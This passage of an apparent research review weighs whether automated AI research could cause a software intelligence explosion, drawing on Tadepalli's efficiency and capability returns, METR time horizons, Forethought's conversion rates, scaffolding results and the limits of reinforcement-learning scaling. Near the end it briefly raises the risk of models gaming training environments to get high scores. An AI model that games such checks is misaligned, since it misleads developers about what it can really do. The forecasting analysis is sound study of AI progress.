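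### How often the simulation gives an explosion

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges meant to span the published evidence.

| | r_E (efficiency) | r_C (capability) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.07 | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| Median of draws | 1.07 | 2.01 | 0.99 |
| 95% interval | 0.45–2.52 | 0.60–8.22 | 0.44–2.21 |
| Share of draws above 1 | 56% | 85% | 49% |

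The median for capability is well below the baseline because much of the range for k and σ is below their baseline values. Both conditions hold in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to support a precise probability.

He is more confident in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. The efficiency returns are lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws, whether or not either is above 1. The growth of research staff doesn't affect this comparison, because both ratios have the same denominator. Using the sector-wide figure of 23% would raise r_E far above 1, but efficiency would still be the slower of the two.

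Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if particular inputs were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%, and knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The rest depends on combinations of efficiency progress with other inputs. An explosion never happens in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happens in 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

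These percentages depend on the ranges he chose. Growth in research staff accounts for 11% of the uncertainty by itself, but he lets it vary only from 0.64 to 1.15 a year. If the range extended down to the sector-wide figure (about 0.21 in the same units), staff growth would account for much more. Better data on running costs would help a great deal, but researchers also need to estimate how much research effort produced the savings.

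### The new time horizons

METR has since revised its measurements. Its old task set had become too easy for the best models, and it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

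That is about 110 days, against the 131 in Tadepalli's calculation. With everything else unchanged, the capability returns rise to:

r_C = 3.45 × 131 / 110 ≈ 4.1

The efficiency returns remain at 1.07 because the horizon is not used to calculate them. Faster horizon growth can therefore add little to the case for an explosion. Efficiency progress is fast enough in only 56% of draws, so both conditions would hold in only 56% even if the capability condition held in every draw.

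However, the new figure can't directly replace the old one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Tadepalli deliberately took k and the horizon trend from the same tasks, but the new trend comes from a different set. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates. This was already a problem for the longest tasks in the old set, since METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Still, 110 days lies within the old trend's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, so the two results are compatible.

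Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for times based on only a few people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. Tadepalli's calculation uses only the growth rate, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect it. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks had stronger human participants, which might change the trend.

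A more serious concern is that past growth may be a poor guide to growth at longer horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks become only slightly harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easier range. Tadepalli's Pareto distribution applies only to tasks longer than four hours, so his calculation depends on the pace beyond that point, which the November tasks are better suited to measuring.

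Some evidence also suggests that horizons grow more slowly in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam, an author and investor, compared METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect r_C, but between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A few months of data from one company cannot establish a long-run rate, but if the slower growth continues, the capability returns are lower than 3.45 and could be the bottleneck.

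Tasks that call for judgment provide similar evidence. Newsroom America reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its research and that its staff found none of them useful. However, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. If some work of this kind stays with humans however long or short the tasks are, the human-only share will stop shrinking. The effect depends on σ. With 5% of the work left to humans, unlimited chips could raise output to at most 20 times what the human researchers would produce alone if σ is zero, 400 times if it is 0.5, and about 2,200 times if it is 0.61.

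### What the model leaves out

Tadepalli describes his work as a theory of how automated labor could contribute to an explosion. The model leaves out experiment compute, so its automated researchers never have to wait for test results. Counting experiment compute as research input, as he does at the upper end of his range, is a rough way to include it. With it counted, research input grew by about 1.15 a year, and r_E falls to 0.8. The model also leaves out the compute for training new systems, so it cannot show whether a shortage of training compute would stop an explosion.

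The assumption that humans always keep some tasks has a fairly small effect on the result. If AI could do all research, the human ceiling would disappear and research output would rise in proportion to X. An explosion would then require only the harder of the two conditions, r_E > 1, as in the single-scale models when they include only cheaper copies. On Tadepalli's ranges, that condition holds in 56% of draws, compared with 49% for both conditions together.

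The model has a bigger gap in how it represents superhuman ability. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at choosing them. Within a single task, Tadepalli treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so doing a task outstandingly well is equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. He acknowledges that his objection to the single-scale models applies here too. In a task such as choosing research directions, many adequate choices may not be worth as much as one excellent choice.

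The data also cover only part of what he means by efficiency. His definition includes better work on tasks that AI can already do, but the published estimates measure only how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed score. A developer that can get last year's score with a third of the compute will instead use as much compute as before to get a better result, if that result is worth more than the savings. Forethought valued a doubling of training efficiency at two doublings of the workforce when the developer uses it to train a better model. If better results are similarly valuable here, r_E could be well above 1.07, so the shortfall in efficiency may partly reflect what the data leave out.

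Both conditions also concern the very long run, and much could happen before then. While AI can do only some of the work, the human ceiling is often far below the total supply of labor, so more capable AI can greatly raise research output without any gain in efficiency. In the earlier example with 10,000 researchers' worth of automated labor, increasing the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 99% raises output from 396 to 10,100.

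Real companies may have even more room to accelerate. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's inference compute could run about 20 million automated researchers. If a company with 2,000 human researchers used a tenth of that capacity for research, its total labor would be about 1,000 times its human workforce. With λ at 0.5 and r_C at 3.45, Tadepalli's equations imply that the growth rate could rise roughly 12-fold before the supply of automated labor became the main limit, even after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If r_E were below 1, progress would eventually slow again and would not meet his definition of an explosion. Progress would still have accelerated drastically, at a pace set by capability rather than efficiency.

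### Slowing efficiency as a policy

Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow frontier AI could prioritize slowing efficiency gains. In his model, keeping r_E at or below 1 rules out an explosion however fast capability improves, and this requires lowering r_E by only about 6% from its baseline value. Slowing capability gains changes the long-run pace only once r_C falls below r_E, and the baseline r_C is far above r_E.

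The 6% is much less certain than the logic behind it. Efficiency returns would have to fall by about 60% if they are really 2.52, the top of his interval, and not at all if they are already below 1. The argument also depends on hardware staying fixed, because new chips add to the supply of automated labor just as efficiency gains do. A cap on efficiency would do little about the temporary acceleration, which comes from AI taking over more of the research, so a government worried about the next few years would also have to watch the share of research that AI can do.

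## The view that more capable researchers matter more than more of them

Suppose one team at an AI company makes training eight times as efficient, while another cuts the cost of running the existing model to an eighth. The first improvement gives the company better automated researchers, and the second gives it eight times as many. Several forecasters expect the better model to speed up research more than the extra copies would. If they are right, gains in training efficiency and post-training are worth more than equal gains in inference efficiency.

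### What a better model is worth in copies

Forethought's conversion rates support this view. Each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of copies according to toy machine-learning experiments, and 2.5 according to studies of human productivity.

Forethought reaches both figures by adding the half-doubling from lower running costs to the better model's gain in output for each unit of compute spent on running it. That gain is 1.2 doublings according to the experiments and 2 according to the human studies. In multiples of the workforce:

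2^1.2 × 2^0.5 = 2^1.7 ≈ 3.2

2^2 × 2^0.5 = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

The human figure is the weaker of the two because it rests on an analogy. Applying human productivity data to AI requires guessing how much training compute corresponds to a given difference in human ability. Elsewhere in the paper, Forethought roughly equates doubling the computation in a lifetime of human learning with a gain of 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations, which would take an average person past about 98% of the population.

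AI models seem to improve much more slowly than that. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ten times the effective compute raises ability by around one standard deviation, with wide error bars. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 were each about one standard deviation better than the model before, and the gains were similar on AIME, a mathematics competition. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. An estimate from the correlation between brain size and IQ gives two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase, and Forethought's 30 points per doubling would give more than six. The slower improvement in AI models is a good reason to trust the 1.7 more than the 2.5, as Forethought does in settling on 2.

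The OpenAI models also suggest that post-training can increase ability, since reinforcement learning probably accounted for much of the improvement. But a computer can check the answers to contest problems, and skill at research may grow more slowly.

In Forethought's median model, the pace of software progress rises with the number of copies to the power 0.3. An eightfold gain in inference efficiency allows eight times as many copies, which speeds up progress by 8^0.3, or about 1.9 times. An eightfold gain in training efficiency speeds it up 2.9 times at the lower conversion rate and 4.8 times at the higher one. Training is therefore the better use of research effort if both gains take the same effort. Inference would be better if the same effort produced more than 1.7 times as many doublings of efficiency as in training at the lower conversion rate, or more than 2.5 times as many at the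 higher one.

A better model also takes time to train, whereas a company can often use a faster kernel at once. To account for this, Forethought assumes that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and that developers use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. These assumptions hardly change the results. The probability of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one is 57% with them and 56% without them. Shortening training runs slows the acceleration, but developers can lengthen them again when progress slows, which softens the later deceleration.

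### What a million-fold gain might buy

One way to test these conversion rates is to use Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute might yield 1,000 times as many AI copies, each more capable and four times as fast. At recent rates, such an increase takes about six years. Forethought applies his figures to a company that already has 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. The company would end up with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed.

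Greenblatt guesses that the gain in ability would equal a 100-million-fold improvement in rank within a profession. Few professions have that many members, so Forethought converts the figure into steps, each equal to the gap between the median technical employee at a frontier AI company and the best. It assumes that the median employee ranks about 1,000th in the world, which makes each step a thousandfold improvement in rank and the whole gain about 2.7 steps.

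If software supplied the entire million-fold increase, training efficiency would double about 20 times. Forethought treats each of these doublings as equivalent to two doublings of the number of copies, so the total gain would equal 40 doublings, or a workforce 10^12 times as large. The extra copies account for a factor of 10^3. The fourfold gain in speed accounts for another factor of 10, because Forethought's model gives more weight to faster thinking than to added copies. Ability has to account for the remaining 10^8, or a factor of 1,000 for each of the 2.7 steps.

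The rate of 2 implies that a company staffed entirely with copies of its best researcher would progress as fast as one with 1,000 times as many median researchers. In the model, the speedup would be 1,000^0.3, or about eightfold. It would be about fivefold at the rate of 1.7 and 17-fold at 2.5. A fivefold or eightfold speedup seems possible for a company that never again wasted a month on a bad idea, but a 17-fold speedup with the same chips is harder to believe.

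### Research taste

Much of the argument depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the best human researcher's job faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It sets the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher at twice the gap between an automated median researcher at a leading company and a superhuman one.

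An earlier milestone is the superhuman coder, which programs as well as the best people but has weaker taste. One of the forecast's methods estimates the speedup from AI running smaller experiments, choosing and designing them better, and wasting less compute. Forethought reports that this method gives a fivefold speedup for the superhuman coder and a 417-fold speedup for the superhuman researcher, a ratio of about 83. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, a company would need 2.5 million times as many copies to get the same improvement from numbers alone. The 417 comes from the forecasters' judgment about AI that does not exist yet, so the exact ratio means little, but it shows how heavily the forecast relies on taste.

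In the AI Futures Project's later model, research effort is the product of research taste and the rate at which the company can run experiments. More copies of an AI can write code faster and keep the chips busy, but they contribute less as experiment compute runs short. If an AI with better taste raises the share of experiments that lead to a useful improvement from one in 20 to one in five, the same chips produce four times as many improvements. The forecasters estimate how fast taste will improve from how quickly AI passed through the human range of ability in other fields. Most of their uncertainty about how fast AI will advance after it automates coding comes from this estimate.

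One argument for large gains in research taste is that people differ so much in it. The best researchers may be ten times as good at choosing experiments as a 90th-percentile researcher, although the two have nearly the same brains and years of experience. If such small differences matter that much, human taste is probably far from any limit. A company could also train a model to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, which is more practice than any person gets. However, some of the gap may come from luck, or from the better colleagues and larger compute budgets that successful researchers attract. It is also easier to train a model to predict an experiment's result than to think of an experiment worth running.

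### Why extra copies may add little

To allow for duplicated work, Forethought assumes in its median case that a group's useful labor rises with its size to the power 0.6, so 1,000 researchers do as much as one researcher working 63 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.4, they would match one researcher working only 16 times as fast. The lower exponent seems too pessimistic for a whole company but may be about right for expanding a large one. With that exponent, going from 100 researchers to 1,000 would be like having the original 100 work 2.5 times as fast.

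A fixed exponent may still overstate how much very large workforces can achieve, because it implies that progress rises without limit as the company adds copies. Some steps have to wait for others. A researcher can't interpret an experiment before it finishes, or design the follow-up before interpreting it. If such steps take up a fifth of a project's duration, even unlimited copies can finish it at most five times as fast. A better researcher may avoid some of these steps by seeing that an experiment is unnecessary.

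More efficient inference brings some extra speed as well as more copies. If a developer shrinks a model by reducing its depth and width in proportion, its parameter count falls with the cube of its depth. A model with an eighth of the parameters has half as many layers and produces each token in roughly half the time. On the same chips, the developer could run four times as many copies at twice the speed, instead of eight times as many at the old speed. In Forethought's model, this increases the speedup from 1.9 to 2.1, which is still less than the 2.9 from an equal gain in training efficiency.

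Evidence from companies already using AI is thin, but it also suggests that extra output from researchers speeds up progress less than proportionally. Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model puts the overall speedup of its research and development at "well short of" twofold. METR (2026) points out that individual researchers may still be more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on compute. METR guesses that overall progress will be twice as fast when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.55, close to the 0.5 that Forethought uses for thinking speed.

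The same note discusses how much more research a person gets done when they produce eight times as much code. The answer depends on whether code can substitute for thinking, writing and running experiments. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other work took as long as before, an eightfold speedup in coding would make the researcher only about 1.8 times as productive. A model that is better at the other half could add more than one that writes code even faster.

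### When many cheap attempts are enough

Within a single task, many cheap attempts can replace a better one if the company has a reliable way to recognize success. Suppose a cheap model solves a problem on 10% of its tries, the tries are independent, and a perfect check identifies any correct solution. The chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

If a better model costs 20 times as much per try, it has to succeed more than 88% of the time to be worth the money. Davidson's example of picking the best of 100 solutions to a math problem also relies on the gain from repeated tries.

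Without a check, the company has 20 answers and no way to choose between them, so its chance of picking a correct one is still 10%. Suppose it has a mediocre check that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Each try then has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of producing a correct solution that passes and a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of producing a wrong one that passes. An accepted solution is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, and extra tries don't change that.

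Repetition also fails when the model almost never succeeds. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, 20 tries give a 0.2% chance of at least one success, and reaching 88% takes about 21,000 tries. The tries may also not be independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A model that always solves a tenth of problems and never solves the rest also has a 10% success rate, but running it 20 times gains nothing. METR's results for GPT-5 partly fit this pattern, since the model failed some tasks of around two hours every time.

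Research projects involve many decisions, so it matters how soon the company can check each one. Suppose a project has five decisions in a row, and the cheap model gets each one right 10% of the time. If a perfect check follows every decision, 20 tries at each give a 52% chance of completing the project. If the only check comes at the end, an attempt at the whole project succeeds once in 100,000 times. A model that gets each decision right half the time would succeed once in 32 times, so being five times as reliable on each decision makes it 3,125 times as likely to complete the project.

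Kernel work is closer to the case with frequent checks, because engineers can quickly test whether a new version is correct and faster. Choosing a direction for the next generation of models is closer to the case with few checks. Testing an idea may require a large training run, and a company can't afford one for every idea that a cheap model proposes.

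## The view that post-training and scaffolding offer the quickest gains

A company can sometimes build a better automated researcher without a large training run. It can give its existing model a search engine, change how the model manages its memory, or train it further on problems with checkable answers. These changes have often taken less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and the company avoids the long wait for a new pretraining run. If automated researchers can make such improvements too, they could make many rounds of them on a single pretrained model.

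The gains so far have been large. It is much less clear how long the company can keep getting them from one pretrained model, or how much of each gain it loses to higher running costs.

### Expressing a gain as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed the techniques of the time and estimated their compute multipliers, which they call compute-equivalent gains. To calculate one, they take a model trained with compute C and note its score with the enhancement. They then estimate the compute, C′, that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the enhancement, and divide:

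compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

They ran no experiments of their own, so they could often give only a lower bound on a gain. Toolformer, for instance, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

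| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute (share of pretraining) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that delegates to copies of itself | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a math test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
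| Fine-tuning on cleaned science and math text | about 5 in science, over 67 in math | about 10% | unchanged |

According to Epoch AI's summary, individual enhancements usually improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would have. These figures are out of date. Developers now train their models to reason step by step, for example, so that gain is no longer available.

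The multipliers also overstate the techniques' value, because extra training compute improves a model at almost everything, while most enhancements help with a narrower range of tasks. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions improved its results on tests of that skill as much as multiplying its training compute by more than 3,900 would have, but it gave no improvement on many other language tests. Some enhancements also make a model more expensive to run. A company that has its automated researchers think step by step gets better researchers, but each costs ten times as much to run, so the same budget covers only a tenth as many.

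The biggest post-training advance since then is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) compared OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. They fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how many times GPT-4o's training compute a GPT model would need to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times. With competition problems from MATH and a mock AIME, and with two versions of Anthropic's Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times and centered on about 10. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

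Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking, which would split a tenfold gain into two factors of about 3.2. Since the new model wrote more even without extended thinking, the training factor is probably smaller.

Forecasts need a yearly rate of post-training progress, but there is very little evidence for one. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, puts the rate at threefold a year. Anthropic called this an informal estimate and, as Epoch AI points out, published no reasoning for it. Outsiders can't estimate the trend themselves because companies disclose too little about the compute they use for post-training.

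### One model in two setups

Scaffolding is the quickest improvement to deploy because it leaves the model unchanged. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

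ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the two setups for the model's predecessor. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With these changes, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, while the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. On games it solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things twice. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported similar effects on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth.

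Because the model is the same in each comparison, this is good evidence that scaffolding alone can both raise ability and lower cost. It is weaker evidence about returns to research. OpenAI already used both settings in its products, so the standard score partly reflects the removal of help the model normally has. Better models also account for most of the progress on this test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the official setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These gains did not require better scaffolding. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most research.

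Gains from scaffolding can also be expensive. On an earlier version of the test, ARC Prize (2025) verified a score of 54% at $30 a task for a system built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The best commercial model without such scaffolding scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

How far can reinforcement learning take a single pretrained model? Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on this question. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, letting it try each problem 16 times. The share of correct answers, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

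R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, a third of C_mid delivers 10% of the possible gain and three times C_mid delivers 90%. This ninefold increase in compute adds 80% of the possible gain, and the next ninefold increase can add at most the remaining 10%. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000.

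Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, including a better loss function (the formula that turns rewards into adjustments), larger batches of problems, and room for longer answers. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

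Other changes mainly affected how quickly performance approached its ceiling, such as how the method averages and normalizes rewards, or whether the chips keep generating new attempts while training continues. But the division isn't sharp. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their complete recipe, the ceiling hardly moved. Going back to the older loss function, for instance, mostly lowered B, from 2.01 to 1.77. With the lower B, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 12 times as much compute instead of nine times.

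A compute multiplier can measure a gain in speed but not a higher limit on performance. If the old method levels off at 0.52, no amount of extra reinforcement learning with it will reach 0.55, so the multiplier for a method that does is infinite.

Later work makes the ceiling look harder to locate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both the S-curve and a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute, using 200 steps of training. Training then continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were unreliable in coding and planning. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one also trained on coding leveled off. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. A company can probably use these curves to forecast what the next doubling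 of compute will bring in a familiar field, but not how many more doublings will be worthwhile.

The pretrained model also matters. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a model's skill at predicting text after pretraining was a good guide to its reasoning score after reinforcement learning. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) describes a stronger view, held by some researchers, that reinforcement learning only sharpens what the pretrained model could already do.

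Cheng and colleagues found partial support for it. Their trained models typically solved more problems on the first try than the models they started from, but fewer within 1,024 tries. A company that can check answers reliably and automatically, and run many copies of a model cheaply, might therefore gain little from the training, or even lose. In one exception, on a puzzle that one pretrained model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

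### Ord's objection

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning has mostly taught models to make good use of longer outputs. In his example from the first reasoning models, training improved the answers somewhat at a given length, but most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once but pays for the longer output on every task. In automated research, the same chips could run only a thirtieth as many copies of the model. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, having fewer copies would slow research 2.8-fold, so the better answers would have to speed it up by more than that to produce a net gain.

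Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning scales badly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute. Ten times as much training raises the score about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens.

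This was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord judged that the leading companies were close to that point, with perhaps one more tenfold increase left that would add little to the total.

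The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, offers an explanation. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, which provides about 3 bits of information per token late in training. In reinforcement learning, it may generate 10,000 tokens before getting any feedback, and a simple success-or-failure result carries at most one bit. On agent tasks that take a million tokens, reinforcement learning can provide about three million times less information per token than pretraining.

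Ord treats this argument with some caution, because the figures are upper limits on learning and knowing whether a proof works may be worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit. He suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they train on, without the broad benefits to other tasks that pretraining brings.

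Trends in AI progress fit this fairly well. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace of frontier progress nearly doubled around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models became prominent. But the metrics that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes, and progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a coding test with unusual restrictions that developers haven't focused on. The early data for WeirdML V2 cover only about a year, so a modest change could have gone undetected. Cheng and colleagues also found that the same mathematics training had opposite effects on many other skills in two different models.

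AI research involves a lot of programming and mathematics, so gains limited to these areas could still help it a great deal, though they would help least with choosing research directions.

### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord mainly by arguing that results that first require long outputs soon become cheaper to reach. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months, equivalent to about five per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year.

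At those rates, a thirtyfold increase in cost disappears in about one and a half to two years. But some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition, which would not help a company whose chips stay the same. With the 3.2-fold yearly gain from software that Tadepalli adopts, the increase would take about three years to disappear.

This reply works for tasks of fixed difficulty, but research keeps moving to harder ones, where the newest model may again need very long outputs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but that each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before. Past a certain point, using the tokens for a fresh attempt helped more than continuing the old one.

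Epoch AI also doubts the factor of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and there are only a few data points for estimating a slope. Better algorithms can also steepen the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of an older standard method, though at much smaller scales than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000 to 100, the same factor as for inference.

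More thinking doesn't always cost more. ARC Prize reports that on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% for about $38,000 at its low reasoning level and 62.7% for $26,000 at its highest. A model that thinks harder about each move may need fewer moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a similar result for office work on a computer, where the model scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in about 47% less time per task.

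Progress did not stall after Ord wrote. But OpenAI credits work on both pretraining and reinforcement learning for GPT-6 Astra, so the model's results don't settle whether he was right about the limits of reinforcement learning alone.

### What the training tasks cost

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces and problem sets where a model can act and receive a score. Environments can cost much more than the fine-tuning compute suggests. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that one data supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. These totals don't separate environments from other data.

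Spending on variety seems to make sense. In small experiments with agents, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times as much data and a model only 1.8 times as large. The Chinchilla rule for pretraining would increase each by a factor of about 3.2. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes how developers brought a 35-billion-parameter agent to the level of trillion-parameter models by training it on long working sessions that averaged 45,000 tokens. They first had to build infrastructure to connect the agent's actions to outside knowledge and to checks on its work.

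Estimates of returns to research effort have to include all this labor, which Davidson and colleagues left out of their cost figures. Anthropic's figure of threefold a year, for example, is compatible with either an explosion or slowing progress, depending on how fast the effort going into post-training grows. If that effort doubles every year, dividing the two growth rates as Tadepalli does gives an r of about 1.6. If it triples, r is 1, and if it grows tenfold in a rush to buy environments, r is about 0.5.

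AI systems may soon build most of the environments. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better environments could drive a software intelligence explosion without larger training runs. People or AI systems would still have to make sure that a model can't get a high score by gaming the test. Every practice attempt would also use inference compute that could otherwise run automated researchers.

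## The view that pretraining gains came largely from larger training runs

Post-training is too new for anyone to measure its returns well. Pretraining has a longer record, and most estimates of r are based on progress in training efficiency. But developers also made their training runs much larger over the same years, and some of the measured progress may have come from that growth rather than new ideas.

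Anson Ho of Epoch AI illustrates the suspicion by comparing two models. His best guess is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two have similar designs based on the transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all language models now use. DeepSeek-V3 has newer versions of some components, and it is a mixture of experts, which means that only part of the network processes each token. It is hard to see how such changes could make it a million times as efficient.

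### Putting the old parts back

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to trace the gains to particular inventions. It starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

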